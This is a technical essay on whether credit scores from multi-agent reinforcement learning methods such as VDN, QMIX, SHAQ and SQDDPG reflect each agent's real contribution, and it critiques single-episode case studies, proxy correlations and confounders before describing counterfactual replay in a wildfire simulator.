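In the formula that Wang and colleagues derived, the constant can differ from state to state, so it can change during an episode. Suppose the values over three steps are 5, 5, 5 for the crew and 2, 2, 2 for the aircraft. Adding −3, 0 and +3 to the crew's values and subtracting the same amounts from the aircraft's gives 2, 5, 8 and 5, 2, −1. Both sets of values fit equally well, but the first suggests that both agents contribute steadily, and the second that the crew's contribution grows while the aircraft's shrinks. A rise in one agent's plotted value is therefore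 not reliable evidence that its contribution is growing.

The starting values affect which split training produces. *An Analysis of Action-Value Temporal-Difference Methods That Learn State Values* (2025) examines the same ambiguity within a single agent, where the value of an action is the value of the state plus the action's advantage. Both parts usually start near zero, and each update changes them by the same amount, so training settles near the solution closest to zero. A lookup-table version of VDN would behave similarly, because each correction to the sum changes both agents' terms equally. If one agent's values started 3 points higher than the other's, much of that difference could remain after training and look like a larger contribution.

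QMIX allows even more freedom. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write VDN and QMIX in one simplified form and call the weight $k_i$ the credit:

$$Q_{tot} = k_0 + k_1 Q_1 + \dots + k_n Q_n$$

*Greedy based Value Representation for Optimal Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same form for two agents, with weights and an added term that depend on the state. One can replace $Q_1$ with $\alpha Q_1 + \beta$ for any positive $\alpha$, divide the agent's weight by $\alpha$, and subtract $k_1\beta/\alpha$ from $k_0$. The team's value does not change, the weights stay non-negative, and the agent ranks its actions as before. Here are three versions of one moment:

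| Version | $k_0$ | Crew: weight × value | Aircraft: weight × value | Team's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 14 |
| Crew's value divided by 10 | 0 | 20 × 0.3 = 6 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 14 |
| Crew's value raised by 5 | −10 | 2 × 8 = 16 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 14 |

Dividing the crew's value by 10 reverses which agent has the higher value and which has the higher weight, and raising it by 5 reverses which has the higher product, so none of the three numbers reliably measures who contributed more. QMIX's real mixing network has several layers, but the first also multiplies the agents' values by non-negative weights and adds a bias. The same adjustments therefore work there if the network that produces the weights and biases is flexible enough.

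When one agent switches actions, the team's value changes by the same amount in all three versions. For example, if waiting had a value of 1 for the crew in the original, switching from digging to waiting would lower the team's value by 4 in each row. This change is therefore a better basis for comparing agents than their separate values, and it is in units of reward. But it is still only a prediction, and it depends on the value of an action the crew did not take.

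## What case studies of single episodes can show

A good fit to the returns doesn't test how the value function divides credit among agents, so readers often have to rely on a few frames from an episode, with a score printed beside each agent. They can judge whether each score looks reasonable given what the agent is doing. This supports the scores only if the comparison could also have shown that they were wrong.

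### SHAQ's frames

The frames published for SHAQ are among the most detailed. The first come from Predator-Prey, a game in which eight predators hunt eight randomly moving prey on a 10-by-10 grid. Two predators that capture a prey together earn the team 10. A predator that tries alone costs the team a penalty, which Wang's thesis puts at 1 for these episodes. Wang and colleagues discuss six agents in two frames:

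| Frame | What the agents are doing | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| First | Two are far from any prey | 2.47 and 2.84 |
| First | Two are beside a prey but do not capture it | 3.29 and 3.12 |
| Second | Two capture a prey together | 4.29 and 4.06 |

They conclude that the scores reflect the agents' contributions, because the scores are lowest for agents far from the prey, higher for those beside one, and highest for those that capture one.

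Every agent acted at random with probability 0.8 in the first frame and took the action it valued most in the second. Random actions are a sensible way to get mistakes from a trained team, which would otherwise make few. But besides whether the agents capture, the frames also differ in positions and preceding moves, either of which could raise a predicted value from 3.2 to 4.2. SHAQ's network outputs a value for every action, so a cleaner comparison could have shown the value of capturing beside the value of the chosen action, for the same agent in the same frame.

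The random actions cause another mismatch. SHAQ's training target uses the value of each agent's best action at the next step, so the score predicts what the team would collect if everyone played well from then on. But most of the later actions in the recorded episode were random.

The rules of the game also allow a rough check of how each choice affected the reward at that step. The distant agents could not have changed it, because capturing works only beside a prey. For the two agents that failed to capture, trying alone would have lowered the team's reward by 1, so each made the better choice given what the other did, although together they missed a reward of 10. In the second frame, if either agent had done something else while its partner still tried to capture, the reward would have dropped from 10 to −1, a difference of 11. The effects are 0, 1 and 11, while the average scores are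 about 2.7, 3.2 and 4.2. The scores also cover later rewards, so this difference does not prove them wrong. But the frames support only the order of the scores, and a value function that had merely learned that reward is near when prey is near could produce much of that order.

The next frames come from 3m, a small StarCraft II map with three soldiers on each side. The agents again act mostly at random. Agent 3 faces away from the enemies, which are out of its range, and has a score of 0.84. Wang and colleagues describe this as "around 0" and take it as confirmation that SHAQ can identify an agent that contributes nothing. The benchmark scales its rewards so that a team can collect about 20 in an episode. An equal share would be 6.7 at the start, so 0.84 is fairly small. But no one had specified beforehand how close to zero the score had to be, and the distant predators, which also achieved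 nothing at that step, had scores of 2.47 and 2.84.

Agents 1 and 2 are both attacking. Agent 1 has lost more health, and Wang and colleagues say its score is higher because it contributes more.

Wang and colleagues also reported scores for VDN, QMIX and QPLEX, another value decomposition method. On a harder map, where eight units face nine, the kiting agent (one that attacks while backing away so that the enemy cannot strike back) had the lowest score under both QMIX and QPLEX. They found this hard to interpret because kiting is important to the team. When the agents acted partly at random, SHAQ's scores were nearly equal for two fighting agents and near zero for one that fled. VDN's score for a fleeing agent was also near zero, but they called this a coincidence because VDN's scores for the two fighting agents were low as well. Under QMIX, the fleeing agent had the highest score.

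But these methods scored different moments, because each controlled its own team. The agent that fled was agent 2 under SHAQ, agent 3 under VDN and agent 1 under QMIX. Differences between the situations may explain some of the differences in the scores. QMIX's values before mixing are also not comparable between agents. A fairer comparison would apply every method to the same recording, as Wang did for SQDDPG before calculating a correlation over many samples.

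### Explanations that would fit the opposite result

More recent papers use the same kind of evidence. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, introduced QCoFr, a value decomposition method with explicit weights for single agents and for groups. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, introduced ELV, which calculates how much each agent depends on each of its teammates. Both papers include StarCraft episodes, and in both, as in SHAQ's frames, one can see what happens to the score of a damaged agent:

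| Method | What the damaged agent does | Its score | Published explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAQ | Keeps attacking | Higher than that of a healthier attacker | It suffers more attacks, so it contributes more |
| QCoFr | Leaves the fight | 0.552, lower than its teammates' | It does not contribute |
| ELV | Loses health | Teammates' dependence on it tends to fall | Relying less on vulnerable agents keeps the team stable |

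The three scores measure different things, so they do not contradict one another. But each explanation seems natural only once one knows the score. If SHAQ had given the damaged agent a lower score, one could have explained it by saying that the agent was about to die and would soon be unable to fight. That explanation would even fit a value function better, because a value function predicts future rewards and the damage the agent has taken is in the past.

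Retreating is just as ambiguous. Xu and colleagues write that the damaged agent withdraws to avoid early elimination, and keeping a soldier alive for later could well be a contribution. Wang and colleagues consider a kiting agent important to its team, although it also backs away from the enemy. Kiting differs from simply leaving a fight, but a single frame of an agent moving away from the enemy may not show which it is doing.

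Researchers also interpret near-equal scores in opposite ways. Wang and colleagues take them as confirming SHAQ's theory, while Xu and colleagues say that the similar values of VDN and QMIX make the agents' decisions harder to interpret.

In their case study of ELV, Sun and colleagues interpret the scores in three phases of one episode and count even an unchanged score as support. At first, agent 1's dependence is split almost evenly between two teammates, 0.502 to 0.498, which they attribute to a simple retreat that needs no particular partner. The scores barely move when the agents then bunch together for a counter-attack, and they take this as a sign that the group stays coherent without large shifts in attention. In the last phase, agent 3 chases an enemy while agent 1 supports it from a distance. Agent 1's dependence on agent 3 rises to 0.541, which they interpret as attention to whoever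 is engaging the key target. This rise of about 0.04 could be meaningful, but judging it requires knowing how much the score fluctuates when nothing of interest is happening.

The SHAQ study includes one testable prediction, that agents taking their best actions have equal scores. Any frame with clearly unequal scores would have counted against it. SHAQ's scores were nearly equal on both StarCraft maps, whereas VDN's were nearly equal only on the small one. This is evidence that SHAQ behaves as its designers intended. But idle agents get equal shares too, so the prediction does not test whether the scores match contributions.

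The choice of frames matters too. If a method gave three agents random scores, the agent that looks idle would have the lowest score in a third of all frames. Someone who looked through ten unrelated frames would then have a 98% chance of finding at least one such frame, since 1 − (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.98. Wang and colleagues give no rule for how they chose their frames. Xu and colleagues show "some key frames", and Sun and colleagues call their three phases representative without saying how they selected them. Readers therefore can't tell how many frames would have looked worse, though this doesn't mean that anyone searched for flattering examples.

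### What happened when researchers changed the game

The closest careful study of such evidence is about a different type of picture, the saliency map. This is a heat map laid over an image to show which parts most affect a network's output. Researchers typically make one by blurring or masking small regions and measuring how much the output changes. People have used these maps to explain how single agents play Atari games.

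*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 of those papers. All 46 treated the bright areas of saliency maps as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 went on to explain its behaviour. Only 3 had further experimental support. For one of these, researchers added a pellet next to a path that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet, as expected if it had memorised the path.

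Many of the other claims would be difficult to test. One is that an agent in a submarine game noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy. Another is that a racing agent "celebrates in advance" when it has nearly reached its target. Atrey and colleagues recommend writing such claims in the form "X is salient, so the agent has learned representation R, which leads to behaviour B". They then tested three claims of this form by changing the game state directly, using versions of Atari games in which researchers can set the position of every object.

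The first claim was about Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps highlight it, so researchers had inferred that the agent learns to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues moved the whole wall sideways. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. The original pattern also changed when they moved the ball and paddle left along with the wall, or reflected the scene. The tunnel's salience therefore depended on its position. The agent might still aim at tunnels in their usual place, but the map is not evidence that it has a general concept of a tunnel.

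The second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The score displayed on the screen was often as salient as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used it as a guide to where it was in the game. The researchers changed the display in four ways:

- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one number for the whole game.
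- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, and the reset and random displays did the most harm. Yet the saliency of the display changed over time in almost the same way as in the unchanged game. For the method that masks whole objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. The highest accounts for only 7.5% of the variation. Three of the four correlations were significant, though weak, by the p-values in Atrey and colleagues' table, although they write that all but one were insignificant.

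The saliency map highlighted the score display, and changing the display did affect the agent's play. However, the map looked much the same whether the agent was coping with the change or failing, so it did not show how the agent used the score.

The third claim was that enemies in Amidar become salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to avoid them. The researchers recorded 1,000 frames and correlated each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player. They then moved salient enemies closer or farther away and recalculated the correlation. If the claim were true, both correlations should be clearly negative.

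| Enemy | Correlation in the recorded game | Correlation after moving the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 |

The value of −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for about −0.03, which would match its p-value of 0.35. Atrey and colleagues say the recorded data show no correlation, but enemies 3 and 4 are exceptions. Someone who happened to watch enemy 4 would have found support for the claim, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸, while the correlation for enemy 3 ran in the opposite direction. Moving either enemy made almost no difference to its saliency. Judging by its p-value, the result of moving enemy 4 is based on only about 130 frames, so a weak effect is possible, but one as strong as the recorded correlation suggests is unlikely.

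Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring what an agent might be doing, but cannot establish it without other evidence. They tested only three claims in two games, and used saliency maps rather than credit scores, so their results do not show that SHAQ's scores are wrong. But viewers make the same inference from both. They see a number or a colour beside some behaviour and think of a cause that would connect them, without observing what would happen if that cause were absent.

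### Where single episodes are useful

Looking at individual episodes is still worthwhile because it is the quickest way to notice gross faults, such as a high score for an agent that is already dead, a score with the wrong sign, or scores attached to the wrong agents. The fleeing agent's high score under QMIX is a useful warning, whether it comes from a bad estimate or from reading QMIX's values as credit.

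One episode can also refute a general claim, though it does little to confirm one. For example, a single idle agent with a high score disproves the claim that idle agents always receive a score near zero, provided that the agent really had no effect.

Single episodes can also show events that averages hide, such as a normally productive agent blocking a teammate. Someone watching the recording might notice this and then know which moment to examine more closely. The Amidar display, for example, suggested a worthwhile experiment.

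Wai, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *MEASE*, went further by making an account of a team's behaviour testable. Their method condenses many recorded episodes into a short timetable of joint actions. In the timetable for four tanks in a StarCraft scenario, the tanks back away and spread out, then advance, and then concentrate their fire on one enemy after another. The researchers made the tanks follow this timetable in ten runs of 1,000 episodes each. The tanks won 93.2% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the original QMIX team. Their win rate fell to 88.1% when the moves at one early step were changed, to 69.9% with a different change a little later, and to 19.8% when the spreading moves were removed.

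If the timetable had left out something essential, the tanks would have lost more often, so the result is much stronger evidence than a sequence of frames with a plausible caption. It does not show that the trained agents follow a timetable internally, or how much each tank contributed. A fixed plan also has an easier task in this scenario because the scenario involves little randomness.

### A case study that could fail

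A study of credit scores can borrow this feature without becoming much more expensive. Suppose researchers want to know whether the lowest of three scores picks out the agent that is contributing least. They could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the prediction before looking at any scores, including what would count as failure. For example, the lowest score must belong to the least useful agent in at least 12 of 20 frames. Random scores would be right in about 7, and would reach 12 in only 1.3% of such studies.
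2. Choose the frames by a rule, such as one randomly drawn moment from each of 20 new episodes. Taking each frame from a different episode keeps them roughly independent. If there are several trained copies of the team, the rule should cover all of them, since each may have learned different scores.
3. Ask at least two people to name the least useful agent in each frame without seeing the scores. They should be able to watch what happens next, because a retreat may pay off later. A third person can settle disagreements, also without seeing the scores, and the report should state how often the first two disagreed.
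4. Calculate scores for the same frames with an untrained value function, meaning the same network with its initial random weights. An agent with no enemies in view has different inputs from one in the middle of a fight, so even random weights may separate the two. If the untrained network is right in 11 frames, then 12 correct answers from the trained one are not impressive.
5. Publish all 20 frames with their scores, including those where the prediction failed. The failures may have something in common, such as a retreating agent, which would suggest what to test next.

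An untrained network is a particularly useful control when the agents' scores are nearly equal. In SHAQ, all agents share the same network weights, and before training the network's outputs are likely to be small and similar for every agent. The scores could then be almost equal even though the network has learned nothing.

The recent papers follow little of this procedure. Sun and colleagues report neither a rule for choosing frames nor a control in their case study, and Xu and colleagues give no rule either. Wai and colleagues did collect 1,000 episodes for each scenario and report the results of their altered timetables, but their study with 31 participants was less strict. The participants watched each episode first without the explanation and then with it, and rated, among other things, whether the explanation contained accurate information. The median ratings were between 3.8 and 4.0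 out of 5. The participants may have judged the explanation accurate because it made sense of what they had just seen.

Hiding the scores prevents that, but the judges can still be wrong. In a recording of a fire, both judges might rank a crew spraying already soaked trees above one walking towards the next outbreak, and a value function trained on many similar scenes might do the same. To find out which crew mattered more, one would have to restart the fire from that moment and have each crew do something else.

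## Correlating scores with behaviour across many episodes

Some simulators cannot restart an episode from a chosen moment, so researchers often use a simpler method that still goes beyond single frames. They collect credit scores from many moments and measure how closely these correlate with an observable quantity, such as an agent's distance to its target. A quantity used this way, in place of the true contribution, is called a *behaviour proxy*.

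The usual statistic is the Pearson correlation, $r$. It is 1 if all the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and 0 if a straight line does not help predict one quantity from the other. Its square is the share of the variance in one quantity that the best-fitting line accounts for.

### SQDDPG's scores and the distance to the prey

In one of SQDDPG's test tasks, three predators chase a prey that moves at random. At every step, the team's reward is minus the distance between the prey and the nearest predator. A catch adds 10 and ends the game.

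Wang and colleagues plotted the scores from several methods for one chase, after rescaling each method's values to a common range. In SQDDPG's plot, predators closer to the prey seemed to have higher scores. To check this, the researchers took what they describe as 1,000 randomly selected transitions, or single steps of the game, and correlated each predator's score with 1 divided by its distance to the prey:

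| Method | Correlation | Variance shared | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQDDPG | 0.321 | 10.3% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| COMA | 0.127 | 1.6% | 0.0005 |
| IA2C | 0.051 | 0.3% | 0.16 |
| MADDPG | 0.009 | under 0.1% | 0.80 |
| IDDPG | 0.006 | under 0.1% | 0.87 |

The last three methods give each agent its own critic but aren't designed to separate that agent's share of the team's reward, so their low correlations are unsurprising. Wang and colleagues note that MADDPG should in theory give every agent the same credit.

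"Shapley Q-value: A Local Reward Approach to Solve Global Reward Games" concludes that SQDDPG's credit is inversely proportional to a predator's distance from the prey, and therefore fair, because a closer predator is more likely to catch the prey. Exact inverse proportion would give a correlation of 1 between credit and closeness (the reciprocal of distance), but the measured correlation is 0.321. A linear relation to closeness therefore leaves about 90% of the variance in the scores unexplained. If scores and closeness were jointly normal, the closer predator would have the higher score in about 60% of randomly chosen pairs of data points, compared with 50% by chance.

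A p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least as far from zero as the one observed if the two quantities were unrelated. For a given correlation, it shrinks as the number of data points grows, so SQDDPG's tiny p-value does not mean that the relation is strong. With 100,000 points, a correlation of 0.03 would have a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻²¹, a hundred times smaller than SQDDPG's, although closeness would account for less than 0.1% of the variance.

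The calculation also assumes that the points are independent. The published p-values correspond to about 750 points, which would fit three predators at each of 250 moments, but predators chasing the same prey at the same moment are not independent. *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed* illustrates the problem with 25 samples measured three times each and treated as 75 observations. A correlation of 0.1 over 100 points has a p-value of 0.32, but entering every point ten times lowers the p-value to 0.0015 without changing the correlation.

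### A close predator that adds nothing

Even a stronger correlation between the scores and closeness to the prey would not show that the scores match contribution, because a predator can be close and add nothing. The reward at each step is the negative of the nearest predator's distance from the prey. If the predators are 1, 1.2 and 5 units away, the reward is −1. It would still be −1 without the second predator, so that predator adds nothing at that step. The nearest predator adds only 0.2, because the reward would be −1.2 without it. If the distances are 4, 9 and 9 instead, the nearest predator adds 5, although it is four times as far away as before.

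SQDDPG aims at Shapley values, which also require a result for a team with no predators. The table sets this to −10, as if the nearest predator were 10 units away:

| Distances | Difference rewards | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1.2, 5 | 0.2, 0, 0 | 3.77, 3.57, 1.67 |
| 4, 9, 9 | 5, 0, 0 | 5.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

Within each moment, closer predators have higher Shapley values, which supports the proxy. But across the two moments, the predator at distance 4 has a higher value than the one at distance 1. Over all six points, the exact Shapley values correlate with inverse distance at 0.55, and the exact difference rewards at −0.18. A method could therefore increase its correlation with closeness by becoming less accurate.

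These figures cover only one step. The second predator may still help catch the prey later, for instance by cutting off its escape. But whether it helps depends on where its teammates are and which way the prey moves, which cannot be inferred from the predator's distance.

COMA's lower correlation is also only weak evidence against it, because COMA's formula should give little credit to a predator that reliably moves towards nearby prey.

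Moghaddasi used a similar proxy as a training reward in the wildfire simulator. The proxy counts the cells an agent treats that are burning or next to a burning cell. Two agents therefore both earn reward for treating the same cell, and an agent earns reward for working near the fire even when that work saves nothing in that step.

### Individual rewards as a yardstick

Some environments calculate a separate reward for each agent, which is better than a proxy. Researchers can train the team on the combined reward and use the individual rewards to check the credit scores. Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, did this in two environments. In Level-Based Foraging, agents and food items have levels, and agents next to food can collect it only if their combined level is high enough. In the Multi-Robot Warehouse, the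 reward comes only when a robot delivers a requested shelf.

The measure they tested, Agent Importance, is an average difference reward:

$$\text{Importance}_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r^t - r^t_{-i}\right)$$

Here $r^t$ is the team's reward at step $t$, and $r^t_{-i}$ is what the reward would have been if agent $i$ had done nothing at that step. The program calculates $r^t_{-i}$ by copying the environment once for each agent and running each copy for a single step. With 20 agents, one step took 0.17 seconds, compared with more than two hours for exact Shapley values.

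Mahjoub and colleagues trained teams with five algorithms, including VDN and QMIX, and evaluated them at 201 points during training, running 32 episodes each time. The average correlation between Agent Importance and the Shapley value was 0.97 for teams of two and 0.96 for teams of three or four. Agent Importance also correlated strongly with the individual rewards. In another test, three foragers had fixed levels of 1, 2 and 3, and their importance scores followed the same order under every algorithm.

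The researchers also checked how often each measure ranked the agents in the same order as the individual rewards. If the correlations follow each agent over the course of training, they may be high simply because the team is improving and all the measures rise together. Ranking avoids this problem because it compares agents at the same stage of training. Agent Importance usually matched the reward ranking, though the Shapley value did so somewhat more consistently.

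In the warehouse, agreement was lower for the two most successful algorithms, and even the Shapley value's agreement sometimes fell below 90%. Mahjoub and colleagues suspect that the many steps with zero reward cause errors. High agreement for the unsuccessful teams is weaker evidence, because when a team delivers nothing, every agent scores zero on every measure.

An agent's individual reward is a better measure of its contribution than its closeness to a target, because the reward is part of what the team earned. A robot waiting beside the delivery point without a shelf is close to its target but gets no reward. However, individual rewards can miss agents who made a reward possible but didn't collect it. For example, a robot gets nothing for clearing a teammate's way. When an item can be collected only by two foragers together, the game's formula determines what each receives, even though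 the team would have lost the entire reward if either had been missing.

Some of the agreement also comes from how the measures work. If a robot does nothing at the step when it would have made a delivery, the team loses the reward for that delivery, which is also the robot's individual reward. But the robot might have delivered the shelf one step later, and then the team would have lost very little from the pause. When the team's reward at a step is the sum of what each agent earns alone, the difference reward equals the Shapley value. The two measures can be far apart when contributions overlap, as with the two crews that wet the same burning cell. A correlation of 0.96 in foraging and warehouse tasks therefore doesn't justify replacing one with the other everywhere.

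Agent Importance comes from a simulator, so these results don't show whether VDN's or QMIX's learned values are right. But one could compare those values with the same withheld rewards.

### Agreement with another learned quantity

Sometimes the standard of comparison is itself a learned value. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) explains a single agent's behaviour using additional networks called influence predictors. Each learns from the agent's experience how strongly one source of reward affects a situation. An explanation might be that the agent avoided a route because the route passes close to dangerous obstacles.

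In one test, the researchers trained an agent to find a diamond in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, and trained 15 influence predictors for things like collecting wood, making a pickaxe and staying healthy. They added up the outputs of the predictors for positive rewards, subtracted those for negative ones, and compared the result with the agent's predicted value. Over nine runs with the same agent and map but different starting points, the average error was 3.13%.

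Alabdulkarim and colleagues present this as a test of faithfulness, and it shows that the predictors' total closely matches the agent's value function. But the predictors and the value function learned from the same experience and could share the same mistakes. If the agent expects a return of 20, the predictors total 20.6 and the actual return is 10, the error by this measure is only 3%. The total can also be right when one predictor is too high and another too low. And if two routes differ in value by only 0.2, an error of 0.6 could reverse an explanation of why one is better.

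The value function in this experiment is also a critic, so it doesn't choose the agent's actions. A separate test in a simpler grid world compared the predictors with the agent's actions. Their combined values picked the agent's action 72% of the time, and a classifier trained on those values did so 76% of the time. When at least one predictor was above a chosen threshold, the combined values matched the agent's action 83% of the time. These percentages are hard to judge because Alabdulkarim and colleagues do not report how often always guessing the agent's most common action would be right. Neither test measures whether avoiding an obstacle improved the agent's return.

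### Other reasons for a correlation

Scores can follow a proxy because both depend on something else, called a confounder. Four are likely in recordings of a team:

| Confounder | How it could produce a correlation | A comparison that avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the episode | Predators approach the prey as the catch gets nearer, so closeness and predicted returns rise together | Different agents at the same moment |
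| Action type | Crews dig mostly near the fire, and the network rates digging highly everywhere | Only moments with the same action |
| Agent type | Crews work closer to the fire than aircraft do, and the network gives all crews higher scores | Only agents of the same type |
| Position | The network gives high scores in the part of the map where fires usually start | Only agents in similar places |

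Pooling data from different times can reverse a correlation. Suppose three predators are at distances 6, 5 and 4 early in a chase and have scores of 3, 2 and 1. Later they are at distances 3, 2 and 1 and have scores of 6, 5 and 4. At both moments, the closest predator has the lowest score. But across all six points, the correlation between distance and score is −0.54, as if closer predators had higher scores. This is Simpson's paradox, which Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) consider more common than people usually think, in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*.

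*Comparison within a moment* removes this problem by subtracting the average score at each moment from the scores at that moment, doing the same with the distances, and correlating the results. In the example, the correlation is then 1, which shows that the closest predators have the lowest scores. *Repeated Measures Correlation* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2017) describes this method for repeated measurements of people, where each person takes the place of a moment. In its made-up data for ten people, the correlation is 0.96 within people but only 0.13 between the people's averages.

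Comparing VDN's values across agents at the same moment can mislead, because value can shift arbitrarily from one agent to another without changing the sum. Following one agent over time removes any constant shift but brings back the problem of time.

*Shuffling* shows how strong a correlation can be without any real link between an agent and its score. Within each episode, the evaluator randomly reassigns the agents' complete score histories, so that crew 1 might get crew 3's scores for the entire fire. This preserves gradual changes in the scores and anything that affects all agents alike. If 4 of 999 shuffles give a correlation at least as strong as the original, the p-value is 5/1,000, counting the original as one of the arrangements. The agents should be of the same type, since otherwise the shuffle also mixes up differences between types. Shuffling each time step separately would make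 the test too lenient, because it would destroy the gradual changes that can produce a correlation by accident.

Neuroscientists have encountered such accidental correlations when looking for neurons whose activity follows the value an animal assigns to an action. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) simulated neurons whose activity drifted at random, independently of the task. A standard test classified 42% of them as value neurons. Without the drift, it classified slightly less than 10%, about what chance would produce in two tests at the 5% level. One remedy, which *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* also describes, is to compare the activity with behaviour from other sessions. The equivalent for a team is to pair the scores from one episode with the distances from another, step by step. If these mismatched pairs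 correlate almost as strongly as the real ones, the original correlation mostly reflects how episodes usually unfold.

*Partial correlation* estimates how much of the relation remains after accounting for a measured confounder. For a score $x$, a proxy $y$ and a confounder $z$, it is

$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

If time in the episode had a correlation of 0.5 with SQDDPG's scores and 0.6 with closeness, the correlation of 0.321 would fall to a partial correlation of only 0.03. Wang and colleagues do not report these two correlations, so readers cannot tell how much of their result would remain. The formula removes only the linear effects of measured confounders. It can also remove part of what an agent contributed. For example, a crew near the fire may contribute by digging, and removing the effect of digging would hide that.

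An untrained network is as useful a control here as in case studies, because a predator's distance to the prey is part of the network's input, so even an untrained network's scores may correlate with it. One should calculate the same correlation for several untrained copies and report the results beside the trained network's. This control can matter a great deal, since Moghaddasi found that untrained critics' rankings of actions were as similar across agents as those of trained critics.

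Even with all these controls, a correlation uses only data from moments when nobody intervened. Atrey and colleagues, by contrast, used counterfactual interventions to test explanations based on saliency maps.

### When there is no correlation

A correlation near zero can rule out a specific claim, such as that credit rises steadily with closeness, for the team and situations tested. The sample must be large and cover a wide range of distances. With only 100 independent points and a measured correlation of zero, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.2, so a weak relation remains possible.

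Two quantities can be related even when their correlation is zero. If crews contribute most at a moderate distance from the fire, their credit at distances 1 to 5 might be 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0. The Pearson correlation is exactly zero, although distance completely determines credit. A plot would show the relation. A narrow range of values can also hide a relation, as Bakdash and Marusich point out. If a well-trained team always keeps its predators close to the prey, distance may vary too little to show an effect.

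A score may fail to correlate with a proxy because the proxy is a poor measure of contribution. In the six-point example, even exact difference rewards would fail a test against closeness, so failing such a test cannot show that a score is unfaithful. Failing to correlate with withheld individual rewards would be stronger evidence against the score, especially in a task where agents rarely depend on one another. Even then, the score might reflect help that the individual rewards leave out, such as clearing a path. Replaying the same moment without that help would show whether it made a difference.

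## Replaying an episode with one action changed

A recording shows what happened after a crew dug, but not what would have happened if it had waited. If a simulator can return to an earlier moment, researchers can run both versions from there and compare the outcomes. The difference is the crew's *replay credit*. Computing it doesn't require a learned value function, so researchers can use it as a reference for checking scores that come from one.

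### The procedure

For a team whose agents all act at the same time, the experiment goes as follows:

1. Freeze the trained policy, so that nothing the agents experience during the test changes how they act.
2. Play an episode and stop at a moment picked by a rule, such as a random step. Save everything that can affect what follows: the state of the world, what each agent has observed and done, and the state of the random number generator.
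3. Choose one agent. Note the probability its policy gives to each possible action, and the actions its teammates chose at that moment.
4. Restore the moment once for each action the agent could take, including the one it took. Carry out that action together with the teammates' recorded actions.
5. From the next step on, let every agent follow the frozen policy, using what it observes in its own version of events. Play to the end and calculate the return.
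6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 several times with new random events, but give all the actions the same events within each repetition.
7. In each repetition, subtract the policy-weighted mean return from the return of each action. Then average the results over the repetitions.

The teammates' actions stay fixed for one step because the agents choose simultaneously, so nobody could have reacted to the change yet. After that, the teammates have to be free to react. If a crew leaves a gap in the line, a teammate may close it, and the gap then harms the team less.

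Let $G(b;\omega_m)$ be the return when the agent takes action $b$ and the random events are $\omega_m$, and let $p(b)$ be the probability of $b$ under the agent's policy. With $M$ repetitions, the replay credit is

$$\hat A(b) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big[G(b;\omega_m) - \sum_{b'} p(b')\,G(b';\omega_m)\Big]$$

This is COMA's formula with measured returns in place of the critic's predictions. To check a difference reward, one would instead subtract the return from the replay in which the agent does nothing at that step, which is usually already among the replays.

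Here is an example with three actions and two random draws. The wind drops in draw 1 and picks up in draw 2, and the returns count the cells the team saves:

| Action | Probability | Return, draw 1 | Return, draw 2 | Credit, draw 1 | Credit, draw 2 | Replay credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dig | 0.5 | 30 | 8 | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.85 |
| Spray | 0.3 | 29 | 8 | −0.3 | +1.0 | +0.35 |
| Wait | 0.2 | 28 | 3 | −1.3 | −4.0 | −2.65 |

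The weighted mean is 29.3 in draw 1 and 7.0 in draw 2. The wind changes the return by more than 20 cells, but subtracting the mean within each draw removes most of that difference. Two draws are far too few for a real test, since the credit for spraying changes sign between them.

### What a saved fire has to contain

Moghaddasi built FLARE, the wildfire simulator in the earlier examples, for this kind of replay. A saved snapshot includes which cells are burning, how long they have burned, how much fuel is left and where the agents have treated the ground. It also includes each agent's position, type, water, timers and previous move, as well as the time and the states of all random number generators.

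Leaving the water levels, refill timers or no-fly timers out of a replay could change the result. An aircraft carries eight units of water, and when it runs out, refilling blocks it for five steps. Random no-fly periods last three to six steps. If a replay did not restore the timers, an aircraft could drop water when it should have been waiting, and the results for every version of the episode would be too optimistic.

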